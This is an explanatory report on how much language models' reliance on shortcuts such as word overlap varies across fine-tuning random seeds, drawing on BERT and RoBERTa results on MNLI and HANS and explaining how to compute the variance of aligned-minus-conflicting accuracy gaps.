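# Checking shortcut claims about fine-tuned language models with the variance of performance gaps across random seeds

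## Shortcut claims, test conditions and random seeds

In machine learning, a shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the correct label in a model's training data but is not what the task is about. To check whether a language model relies on a shortcut, researchers compare its accuracy on test items where the shortcut gives the correct answer with its accuracy on items where it gives the wrong answer. If the model does well only where the shortcut works, it probably relies on the shortcut. This conclusion applies to the model tested and may not hold for another model trained in the same way, because training involves chance and the difference between the two accuracies can change a great deal from one training run to the next.

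McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two of those copies had the same training data and were both right about 84% of the time on ordinary test sentences. They differed on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. One copy got 66% of such pairs right and the other got 0%, while guessing would give 50%. A model that answers yes whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first would score 0%, so the weaker copy behaves as if it had learned that rule. If the researchers had trained only that copy, they might have concluded that BERT cannot tell who visited whom, whereas the other copy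 alone would have suggested a much milder problem.

### Fine-tuning, runs and seeds

BERT's training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large body of raw text, partly by filling in masked words. Fine-tuning then adapts it to one task with labelled examples. According to *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), practitioners usually replace the pretrained output layer with a new one for the task, then train the whole model.

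The new layer is tiny. *BERT* (2018) defines it with one weight for each pair of a label and a number in the model's internal summary of the input. That summary has 768 numbers in the smaller standard BERT, so a task with three labels adds 2,304 weights. For the larger BERT on two-label tasks, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) gives 2,048 new weights in a model of 340 million.

These new weights usually start at random values. The order of the training examples is also random, and it matters because the model adjusts its weights after every small batch (32 examples in the original BERT recipe), so a different order leads to different adjustments. The training program generates these random choices from a number called the seed. Using the same seed again gives the new layer the same starting weights and the examples the same order, while changing the seed redraws both. A run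 is one complete training from a given starting point with one seed, and each of the 100 copies came from one run.

Pretraining also uses a random seed. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT, so they differ only in their fine-tuning seed. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated pretraining 25 times and released the models, so others can study the pretraining seed as a separate source of variation.

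Fine-tuning a much larger model involves the same two random choices, but *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare there because each run is expensive. Size does not seem to remove the problem. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a model of 35 billion parameters, results varied more between seeds than they did in response to any change of data or training recipe that the researchers tried. (That model sends each input through only some of its parts, which may add variation of its own.)

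### Natural language inference and the MNLI training set

The task in the doctor-and-lawyer case is natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral otherwise. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me."

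A standard training set for this task is MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, taking premises from ten genres of written and spoken English, including telephone conversations and travel guides. For each premise, crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The training set has 392,702 pairs from five of the ten genres. Test pairs from those five genres are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data.

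In MNLI's training set, pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise are usually labelled entailment, a regularity that nobody planned. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 such pairs with that label and 261 with another. The rule "if all the words recur, answer entailment" is therefore right in 89% of the cases to which it applies, although word overlap does not guarantee entailment.

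An ordinary test score barely depends on whether a model follows this rule. The 261 exceptions make up about 0.07% of the training set. If exceptions are equally rare among the 9,815 in-distribution pairs on which the copies of BERT scored about 84%, those pairs include six or seven exceptions, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, which became apparent only when it was tested on images with the shapes moved, not on new images with the same layout. This report uses "shortcut" for the feature on which a decision rule depends, whereas Geirhos and his co-authors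 use it for the rule itself. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good in-distribution scores. They show that training runs that differ only in seed can produce models with different shortcuts.

### HANS and the gap

Detecting such a rule requires a diagnostic set, a test set built to reveal whether a model uses a particular shortcut or ability. The doctor-and-lawyer pair comes from a diagnostic set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published with the counts above. HANS targets three heuristics, or rules of thumb, that each lead to the answer "entailment".

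| Heuristic | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis... | Aligned item | Conflicting item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
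| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The heuristic applies in both conditions. It gives the correct answer in the aligned condition, where the hypothesis follows from the premise, and the wrong answer in the conflicting condition, where the hypothesis does not follow.

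The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. In HANS, no item for a broader heuristic also falls under a narrower one. Each heuristic has five sentence templates per condition, with 1,000 items generated from each template, for a total of 5,000 aligned and 5,000 conflicting items. The nouns and verbs combine plausibly in either direction, so a model cannot reject a swapped sentence merely for being odd. Every verb occurs at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, which makes unfamiliar grammar a less likely explanation for a failure. HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear for these sentences. An answer of contradiction or neutral counts as "non-entailment", and chance accuracy is 50%.

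The gap is one model's accuracy in the aligned condition minus its accuracy in the conflicting condition. The BERT model in the original HANS experiments scored 95% on aligned lexical-overlap items and 16% on conflicting ones, a gap of 79 points. Its average gap over the three heuristics was 85 points. Crowdworkers who judged a sample of HANS scored 75% on aligned items and 77% on conflicting ones, a gap of −2 points. Their gap is small because the subtraction removes difficulty that the two conditions share, and their mistakes fell about evenly on both. A gap near zero does not prove competence, since a model that guesses at random would also have one.

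HANS sentences come from templates rather than MNLI's sources, so they are out-of-distribution. Unfamiliar material can lower a score for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. For this reason, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) treats out-of-distribution accuracy and reliance on shortcuts as separate measures when ranking question-answering models. The aligned condition partly controls for this effect, because its sentences are just as artificial as the conflicting ones.

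### Describing how gaps differ between runs

Suppose four runs give gaps of 60, 60, 80 and 80 points. The mean is 70. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean: each gap lies 10 points away, so each squared distance is 100, and so is the variance. Its square root, the standard deviation (SD), is 10 points. The SD is easier to read because it is in the same units as the gap. (Estimating the variance of all possible runs from only a few takes a small correction, which comes with the full formula.)

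The standard error is the uncertainty of the estimated mean. It equals the SD divided by the square root of the number of runs, so with an SD of 10 points it is 5 points for four runs and 1 point for a hundred. More runs make the estimate of the mean more precise, but the SD stays near 10. The number after a ± sign can be either, and a reader who mistakes a standard error for an SD will think the results vary far less between runs than they do.

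The covariance between aligned and conflicting accuracy measures whether they rise and fall together across runs. Some seeds might produce models that are more likely to answer "non-entailment" regardless of the sentences. Those models gain accuracy on conflicting items and lose it on aligned ones, which makes the covariance negative. The gap then varies more than it would if the two accuracies moved independently.

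### Three claims that people run together

"BERT relies on lexical overlap" can be a claim about one trained model or about models trained the same way. In papers that compare methods, it often becomes a third claim, that one method relies on the shortcut less than another, and each of the three needs different evidence.

The claim about a particular model needs no runs with other seeds. If the model scores 95% on one set of 5,000 items and 16% on another, that is how it behaves, and that is what matters to anyone about to use it. The remaining doubts concern the test items and whether the behaviour reveals its cause. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen were careful to call their results consistent with the heuristics. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test for the cause by removing the surface feature from a sentence pair, keeping the correct label the same, and measuring whether the model's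 probability for the label associated with that feature falls.

A claim about models trained this way also covers runs that nobody has carried out. Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact (a single model) from the procedure that produced it. A mean gap alone cannot settle a claim about the procedure. A mean of 70 points could come from ten runs with gaps near 70, or from seven runs with gaps of 100 and three with gaps of 0. In the second case, "models trained this way use the shortcut" is true of only seven of the ten models. The mean is also an estimate, and it may be far off when there are only a few runs.

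Comparing two methods on their means brings in the chance variation of both. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, showed how misleading chance variation can be by comparing a method with itself. For each of seven text-labelling tasks, they trained the same neural network 100,000 times with different seeds, divided the models into two groups as if they came from two methods, and tested pairs across the groups for a significant difference. At the 5% threshold they used, at most 5% of pairs should have differed significantly, but 11% to 34% did, depending on the task. The two models in such a pair really could differ in accuracy, so the significance test was not at fault, but the same method had produced both models.

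In the original HANS results, SPINN, a network that works from a parse tree of each sentence, scored 6% on conflicting subsequence items and BERT scored 4%, with one set of scores reported for each model. McCoy, Min and Linzen's later BERT runs ranged from 1% to 14% on those items, so another seed could easily have put BERT ahead.

Some differences between methods are large relative to the variation across seeds. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with three seeds per method. On conflicting lexical-overlap items, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 9.5% with an SD of 9.8 points. Product of experts, which combines the main model during training with a shallow one that sees only the shortcut features, averaged 54.3% with an SD of 18.9. A reweighted variant of it averaged 55.5% with an SD of 18.5. Accuracy on HANS's aligned items stayed above 97% for all three methods, so their performance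 gaps differ by nearly the same amounts as their accuracies on conflicting items. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and product of experts is about 12 points. The observed difference of 45 points is more than three times that, although three runs are few. Between product of experts and its variant, the standard error is about 15 points and the difference about 1, so a new set of seeds could reverse their order almost as easily as preserve it.

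Many reported improvements fall between these two cases. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned two newer models, LLaMA and Qwen, on a small part of MNLI. Its method raised accuracy on conflicting HANS items from 39.2% to 47.5% for LLaMA and from 45.1% to 50.3% for Qwen. These gains of five to eight points may well be real, but how much weight they deserve depends on how much those models' scores vary when only the seed changes.

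## How much shortcut reliance varies between repeated runs

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT for three passes through MNLI's training set, changing only the fine-tuning seed. BERT is now an old model, and its scores are a poor guide to those of current models. But with 100 runs, we can distinguish failures that occur under every seed from failures that depend on the seed.

### Similar MNLI scores and different HANS scores

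On ordinary MNLI test items, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. Two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the items on average, whereas two models with 84% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on only about 72%. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 items right and the same 526 wrong. Some of those 526 probably have the wrong label, and others require counting or world knowledge. Some have a hypothesis that reuses most of the premise's words but doesn't follow from it. In one, a man leaves his mare behind and borrows another horse, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses. McCoy and colleagues take the shared failure on such items as further evidence that the copies learned the lexical overlap heuristic.

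The same copies differed far more on HANS. The table gives their accuracy in percent, with the SD in points.

| HANS items | Mean | SD | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, lexical overlap | 96 | 1 | 93 | 98 |
| Aligned, subsequence | 99 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Aligned, constituent | 99 | 1 | 96 | 100 |
| Conflicting, lexical overlap | 28 | 12 | 5 | 55 |
| Conflicting, subsequence | 5 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
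| Conflicting, constituent | 13 | 4 | 3 | 24 |

For lexical overlap, the gap between accuracy on aligned and conflicting items averaged 68 points. The run that scored 5% on conflicting items had a gap of at least 88 points, since no run scored below 93% on aligned ones. The run that scored 55% had a gap of at most 43. These two models were trained with the same procedure and were at most 1.2 points apart on MNLI, yet their gaps differed by at least 45 points. The single BERT model in the original HANS experiments had a gap of 79 points, which is 11 points above the mean but ordinary for this procedure.

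HANS divides the conflicting lexical-overlap items into five constructions. On subject-object swaps, the copies' mean accuracy was 19%, with an SD of 17 points, and the two copies already described had the lowest and highest scores, 0% and 66%. Accuracy ranged more widely, from 4% to 76%, when a phrase such as "behind the manager" followed the subject. Every copy failed on passives, rejecting inferences such as "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers" at most 4% of the time.

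Accuracies on these constructions tend to rise and fall together. The SD for lexical overlap as a whole, which averages the five constructions, is 12 points. It would be about 6 if the accuracies were uncorrelated across runs and 13 if they were perfectly correlated. The copies therefore seem to differ more in something general, such as how strongly they follow word overlap, than in how well they handle particular constructions. A general tendency to answer "non-entailment" could have a similar effect, but it should also lower accuracy on aligned items, which hardly varied.

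### Which claims the variation weakens and which it strengthens

The variation between runs undermines the claim that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI cannot distinguish subject from object, which the run that scored 0% on subject-object swaps seemed to support. The best run is still far from mastering the task, but it scored 55% on conflicting items and at least 93% on aligned ones, which is better than guessing would produce.

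The 100 runs strengthen the claim about the subsequence heuristic. The gap was at least 84 points in every run, so an unlucky seed can't explain it. For the constituent heuristic, the gap was at least 72 points in every run. The runs also support the weaker claim that every copy favoured lexical overlap to some degree. The seed affected how strongly they favoured it, but the gap was always at least 38 points.

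How firm a claim is also depends on how broadly it is stated. Scores on constituent items as a whole were consistently low, but accuracy on one of their five constructions ranged from 14% to 70%. In that construction, the hypothesis repeats a clause that follows a word such as "unless". For example, "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" does not imply that the senators ran. Some copies usually recognised this, while others usually did not. When the hypothesis repeated the other clause of such a sentence, no copy scored above 3%. It is therefore safer to say that BERT accepts constituents of the premise than that it ignores the word "unless".

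Accuracy cannot fall below 0%, so runs that fail almost every item will have a small SD in accuracy even if they differ in how close they come to the right answer.

### Why the runs might differ

McCoy and colleagues explain the variation in terms of the loss, a number that measures how far a model's answers are from the correct labels. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. A local minimum is a setting of the weights from which any small change would raise the loss. If several minima are about equally low, the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one a run reaches. The minima differ little in their loss on MNLI because so few of its training pairs contradict the lexical overlap rule.

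The other half of the explanation is BERT's weak inductive bias. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency, independent of the training data, to arrive at some solutions rather than others. A learner with a strong bias toward rules based on sentence structure would learn the same rule more often across seeds.

McCoy and colleagues write that the variation "likely reflects" many local minima, but this is a conjecture, since they did not examine the loss around their trained models. Some runs may instead have stopped before reaching any minimum, since each made only three passes through the data. The researchers also propose models with stronger inductive biases and training data that covers more constructions as remedies, but they did not test either.

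Earlier experiments had found similar variation on artificial tasks. In one that McCoy and colleagues cite, Weber and co-workers trained 50 copies of a network to replace symbols in a sequence. The copies consistently scored above 99% in-distribution, but their scores on the most variable out-of-distribution test ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. The designers of such tasks had deliberately left certain examples out of the training data, whereas nobody designed MNLI to be ambiguous in this way, so the BERT results show that an ordinary training set can produce the same effect. At about the same time, Xiang Zhou and co-workers measured variation in three models on twelve datasets, but with fewer runs, ten per model.

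### Thirty runs of RoBERTa

In the master's thesis *Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability*, Diender (2023) repeated the experiment with 30 runs of RoBERTa. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its pretraining hides a new selection of words each time a passage recurs and omits the task of judging whether one sentence follows another. Diender kept the fine-tuning settings close to those of the BERT study and compared the results with that study's published outputs.

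RoBERTa averaged 86% on MNLI, two points more than BERT, again with little variation between runs. The two models differed much more on conflicting HANS items. Each entry below gives the mean accuracy in percent, the SD in brackets, and the range.

| Conflicting item | BERT, 100 runs | RoBERTa, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 19 (17), 0–66 | 91 (6), 67–99 |
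| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 1 (1), 0–4 | 18 (10), 1–41 |
| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. → The senator saw the actor. | 7 (4), 0–23 | 46 (9), 31–65 |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | 6 (4), 0–17 | 17 (10), 4–37 |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. → The doctors resigned. | 0 (1), 0–3 | 0 (0), 0–1 |

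The SD is a better basis for comparison here than the range, which tends to widen as runs are added. On subject-object swaps, the SD fell from 17 points for BERT to 6 for RoBERTa, and the worst RoBERTa run did slightly better than the best BERT run. On the other lexical-overlap constructions, except passives, the SD fell from 14–18 points to 5–8.

Averaged over the five constructions for each heuristic, Diender's figures give RoBERTa a mean gap of about 29 points for lexical overlap, compared with 68 for BERT. The improvement was smaller for the other two heuristics, with the gap falling from 94 points to about 77 for subsequence and from 86 to about 72 for constituent. RoBERTa still failed almost completely on some constructions, including the last one in the table.

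On several constructions, the variation was larger for RoBERTa than for BERT. BERT's SD on passives was 1 point because every run failed. RoBERTa had partly learned to handle them, and its runs ranged from 1% to 41%. The same thing happened with "probably" and with relative clauses after the subject. On swaps, most RoBERTa runs were close to 100%, so they had less room to differ. The constructions with the largest SD in one model may therefore not have the largest SD in its successor.

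These results are relevant to the conjecture about inductive bias. Because the architecture was the same, some of the bias that leads runs to the same solution may come from the pretrained weights. Diender did not test which change in pretraining mattered or whether the loss had fewer competing minima.

The RoBERTa runs also agreed less than the BERT copies on individual MNLI items. Diender found that two BERT copies shared about two-thirds of the errors that at least one of them made, while two RoBERTa runs shared about half. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76 for BERT and 0.63 for RoBERTa. The seed may not account for all of this difference, because the RoBERTa runs used different graphics processors, which can also change the outcome of training.

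### Agreement on individual answers

Two runs can have the same accuracy and still answer many items differently. On a yes-or-no task, two models that are each right 60% of the time could agree on as few as 20% of the items, if they never err on the same item. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Bui, Savova and Wang, 2025) measures both this disagreement and the variation in accuracy. It defines consistency as the share of test items on which two runs give the same answer, and correct-consistency as the share on which both give the right answer. It averages each measure over all 45 pairs of ten runs. The 93.1% agreement among the BERT copies on MNLI is also a measure of consistency.

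Bui and colleagues fine-tuned two models on twelve tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language-understanding tests, with ten seeds per task. They updated all of the approximately 350 million weights in RoBERTa-large. For Llama 3.2 3B they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, here about 2.3 million.

Their tables label variation "VAR", and the text calls it variance, but the formula takes a square root, so the figures are standard deviations in percentage points. For COPA, a task about causes and effects, RoBERTa-large has a VAR of 16.83. This is a standard deviation of about 17 points, not the roughly 4 points that a variance of 16.83 would imply.

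RoBERTa-large's SD ranged from 0.06 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, to 17 points on COPA. GLUE and SuperGLUE both include an entailment task called RTE, but the SD was 1.5 points on the GLUE version and 16.7 on the SuperGLUE version. This large difference suggests that the training set-up affects the SD as well as the task.

A single bad run can account for much of an SD. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) used five seeds and reported an SD of 0.24 points for RoBERTa-large on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The published version used ten seeds and reports an SD of 7.35 points. The new mean and SD are consistent with nine runs scoring about 85% and one scoring about 61%. The extra seeds may not fully explain the change, because the two versions describe their training settings differently. However,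 a failure that affects one run in ten would be missing from most sets of five runs.

Llama's SD was smaller than RoBERTa-large's on ten of the twelve tasks, but its answers were not consistently more stable. On BoolQ, Llama's SD was only 1.6 points, much smaller than RoBERTa-large's, yet two Llama runs disagreed on 19% of the questions, compared with 13% for RoBERTa-large. Bui and colleagues suggest that Llama's accuracy varied less because LoRA trains so few weights, or because of the model's architecture. Their comparison changed both at once, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

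None of these tasks has aligned and conflicting conditions, and the study left out MNLI, so it provides no performance gaps. Low variation in ordinary accuracy is weak evidence that shortcut reliance is stable, and high agreement on ordinary items is not much better. The BERT copies varied even less in accuracy on MNLI than Llama did on BoolQ, and they agreed on 93% of ordinary items. Yet the copies that scored 5% and 55% on conflicting lexical-overlap items must have disagreed on at least half of those items. The consistency measure therefore has to use conflicting items to be informative about a shortcut.

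### Newer decoder models

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which process a whole input at once and do not generate text. Most current language models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, are decoders, which generate text piece by piece. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that fine-tuned decoders on data with a shortcut and reported the gap over ten or more runs, although one may exist. The closest studies used one to four seeds.

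Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three decoder models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on MNLI and three other datasets, using three seeds. They then removed the smaller components of the weight changes made by fine-tuning. On MNLI, this reduced the accuracy gap between items that fit the shortcut and items that do not by 23% to 45%, depending on the model, and lowered overall accuracy by less than two points. Because the method alters a model that has already been fine-tuned, each run can be compared before and after the removal, which cancels out much of the variation between seeds. That variation does not cancel out when estimating how large the gap usually is in these models, and three runs give only a rough estimate of the gap's SD.

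In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on subsets of MNLI in which word overlap predicted the label to different degrees. When word overlap predicted the label in 99% of the training examples, Llama scored 95.8% on test items that fit this rule and 81.1% on a balanced set, 14.7 points lower. About half of a balanced set fits the rule, so the gap between items that fit it and items that break it would be about twice as large, or 29 points.

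These results come from a single seed, 42, as does the main test of Singh's remedy, a training penalty that cut Llama's difference from 15.0 points to 4.8. An appendix adds curves for three more seeds and describes the trends as the same, but it gives no standard deviation. The plots label only the seed 42 curves "observed" and the others "illustrative", so the extra curves are a poor basis for estimating how much the gap varies.

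With so few seeds, a study can easily miss a less common outcome. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) points out that one seed, or the mean of a few, will usually land near the most common result for models trained to add numbers, whose runs divide into successes and failures. A mean and an SD are not enough to tell whether the 100 BERT copies also form separate groups. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, which used three seeds, notes that the effect of training randomness on behavioural measures such as biases remains largely unexplored.

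Speech recognition provides indirect evidence that current decoders can show the pattern found in BERT. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a language model to transcribe speech and compared six seeds. The share of words transcribed wrongly differed between seeds by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings from the same source as the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection from a different source. The output layer did not start from random weights in this experiment, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With three seeds of a model whose decoder was four times as large, the differences were 0.06 and 2.66 points. However, the Common Voice figures compare out-of-distribution error rates, not performance gaps.

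## Calculating the gap and its variance run by run

To measure how much a gap varies, the evaluator first calculates the gap within each run, then summarises those gaps across runs. Many papers instead summarise each condition separately, and readers usually cannot recover the SD of the gap from the published numbers.

### From two scores per run to a mean gap and an SD

Every run needs a score on the same aligned items and the same conflicting items. The evaluator should also use the same rule in every run to choose which saved copy of the model to test, and should set that rule before seeing any diagnostic scores. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) tracked ten runs of BERT during training and found that accuracy on MNLI was very stable while accuracy on HANS fluctuated. Picking a copy by its HANS score could therefore change the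 gap considerably.

The next step is to subtract each run's conflicting accuracy from its aligned accuracy, which gives one gap per run. The table shows an invented example with five runs, with accuracies in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Run | Aligned | Conflicting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 30 | 66 |
| 2 | 94 | 38 | 56 |
| 3 | 97 | 27 | 70 |
| 4 | 88 | 60 | 28 |
| 5 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
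| Mean | 93 | 41 | 52 |
| SD | 3.9 | 13.9 | 17.7 |

The gaps differ from their mean of 52 by 14, 4, 18, −24 and −12 points. The squares of these differences add up to 1,256. Dividing by four gives a variance of 314, and taking the square root gives an SD of 17.7 points.

The divisor is four rather than five because the runs are a sample. The five gaps lie closer to their own mean than to the unknown mean of all possible runs, so dividing by five would make the variance too small on average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) omits this correction when calculating variance over test questions, but the correction makes almost no difference with hundreds of questions. With only five runs, omitting it would lower the SD to 15.8 points.

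Even the corrected SD tends to be slightly too low when there are few runs, because taking the square root introduces a small bias. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* removes this bias with a further factor, c4. In the invented example, this would raise the SD from 17.7 to 18.9. Either version is acceptable if the paper states which one it reports.

For a plain difference between two conditions, subtracting the two means gives the same mean gap as subtracting within each run and then averaging (93 minus 41 is also 52). This isn't true of every kind of gap. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* measures the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among speaker groups. Suppose there are two groups, and the error rate is 10 points higher for the first group in one run and 10 points higher for the second in another. Subtracting within each run gives the correct mean gap of 10 points, while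 averaging each group's error rates across runs first would wrongly give zero.

### Why error bars on each condition are not enough

In each run, the gap's deviation from its mean equals the aligned score's deviation minus the conflicting score's deviation. In run 4, the aligned score is 5 points below its mean and the conflicting score is 19 points above its mean, so the gap's deviation is −5 − 19 = −24 points.

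Write a for the aligned distance and c for the conflicting one. The squared distance of the gap is then (a − c)² = a² + c² − 2ac. Adding this up over the runs and dividing by the number of runs minus one turns the first term into the variance of the aligned scores, the second into the variance of the conflicting scores, and the product ac into their covariance:

Var(A − C) = Var(A) + Var(C) − 2Cov(A, C)

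A is aligned accuracy and C is conflicting accuracy. In the example, Var(A) is 15 and Var(C) is 192. The products ac of their deviations from the mean are −33, −3, −56, −95 and −27. These add up to −214, and dividing by 4 gives a covariance of −53.5. The formula then gives 15 + 192 − 2(−53.5) = 314, the same variance as before.

The covariance depends on how the aligned and conflicting scores are paired. Suppose the same ten scores were paired so that both conditions rise together: 88 with 27, 90 with 30, 94 with 38, 96 with 50 and 97 with 60. The gaps would be 61, 60, 56, 46 and 37. The mean gap is still 52, and each condition has the same mean and SD as before, but the covariance is now about +51 and the SD of the gap falls from 17.7 to 10.3. A bar chart with an error bar on each condition would look the same for both pairings.

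*Within-subject confidence intervals for pairwise differences in scatter plots* (Schütz and Gegenfurtner, 2025) demonstrates the same effect on 30 simulated pairs of measurements. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.67 (correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1), and their means differed significantly. Shuffling the values of one measurement removed the correlation and made the difference non-significant, although the error bars for the separate measurements did not change.

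The separate SDs do limit the SD of the gap. It must lie between their difference and their sum, because the absolute value of the covariance cannot exceed the product of the two SDs. In the example, those limits are 10.0 and 17.7 points, and the two pairings nearly reach both.

The limits can be far apart in published results. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with a loss that gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently and correctly, and averaged five runs at each strength of this down-weighting. At the highest strength, accuracy was 15.2% (SD 19.9 points) on aligned lexical-overlap items and 90.5% (SD 14.1 points) on conflicting items. The mean gap was −75 points, and its SD could be anything from about 6 to 34 points, so the gaps in the five runs could have been very similar or very different.

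### An interval for the mean gap

A 95% t-interval shows the uncertainty of the mean gap, which is given as the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The multiple comes from Student's t distribution and is larger with fewer runs, because the SD is then less certain. For five runs it is 2.78.

The standard error in the example is 17.7 divided by the square root of five, or 7.9 points. Multiplying by 2.78 gives 22, so the interval runs from about 30 to 74 points. If someone repeated the five-run experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true mean gap. This assumes that the distribution of gaps is roughly bell-shaped, which it would not be if the runs fell into separate groups.

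Such an interval estimates the mean gap, though people often read it as the range in which most runs fall. In the example, run 4 has a gap of 28, which is outside the interval. A 95% interval for a single new run would extend from about −2 to 106 points. Its upper end is above the maximum possible gap of 100, so five runs with this much variation are of little use for predicting the sixth. With 100 runs and the same SD, the interval for the mean would shrink to about 48 to 56 points.

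The pairing affects this interval too. The re-paired scores give an interval from about 39 to 65 points, around the same mean.

### Why the covariance can be negative

Readers who know paired comparisons from other settings will probably expect a positive covariance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same formula to compare two language models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so the models' scores rise and fall together, and accounting for the pairing makes the comparison more precise without extra data. *Confidence intervals for two sample means* (Pfister and Janczyk, 2013) gives an invented example in which five people each rate the experimenter under two conditions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is ±0.88 points when the ratings are paired by person and ±2.40 points when they are treated as coming from separate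 groups.

In both settings, a researcher who ignores the pairing is too cautious. With aligned and conflicting accuracy, ignoring it can make the researcher too confident, because a bias towards one label raises accuracy in one condition and lowers it in the other. If a new seed makes a model switch from "entailment" to "non-entailment" on another 5% of the items in each condition, the model loses 5 points on aligned items and gains 5 on conflicting ones, so its gap shrinks by 10 points.

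The 100 copies of BERT show this pattern. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that, for each of the three heuristics, the copies with higher accuracy on conflicting items tended to have lower accuracy on aligned ones.

A model's lean toward one label can also be specific to one construction. In the original HANS experiments, McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to BERT's training data but left out certain types. When they left out passives whose correct label was "entailment", the model got 0% of such passives right. The training data still contained many passives labelled "non-entailment", and they suggest that BERT had learned to give that answer for every passive premise. We cannot tell from the variance alone whether a smaller gap reflects better grammar or just a different preferred label.

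When the covariance is unknown, it can be set to zero. Sellam and colleagues do this when they compare two sets of models that do not share seeds, and they point out that it overstates the uncertainty only if the errors are not negatively correlated. They consider the assumption fairly safe, because there is little reason for the seeds of two separate models to pull their scores in opposite directions. The assumption is less safe when the same model is scored on two conditions, because a lean towards one label pulls the two scores in opposite directions. In the invented example, assuming zero covariance would give an SD of 14.4 points instead of 17.7.

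### Scores near the ceiling

On HANS, models usually score close to 100% in the aligned condition, as *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) notes. Scores that are all near the ceiling have a small SD. The covariance between the two conditions is then small too, since it cannot exceed the product of their SDs. The gap is therefore roughly 100 minus the conflicting accuracy, and its SD is nearly the same as that of the conflicting accuracy. Readers can thus estimate the gap and its SD even if a paper reports only the conflicting accuracy and its SD.

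Because accuracy on aligned items is already near its ceiling, a run that leans more strongly towards "entailment" loses accuracy on conflicting items but can gain almost nothing on aligned ones. A covariance near zero between the two accuracies is therefore weak evidence that the runs have the same preference between labels.

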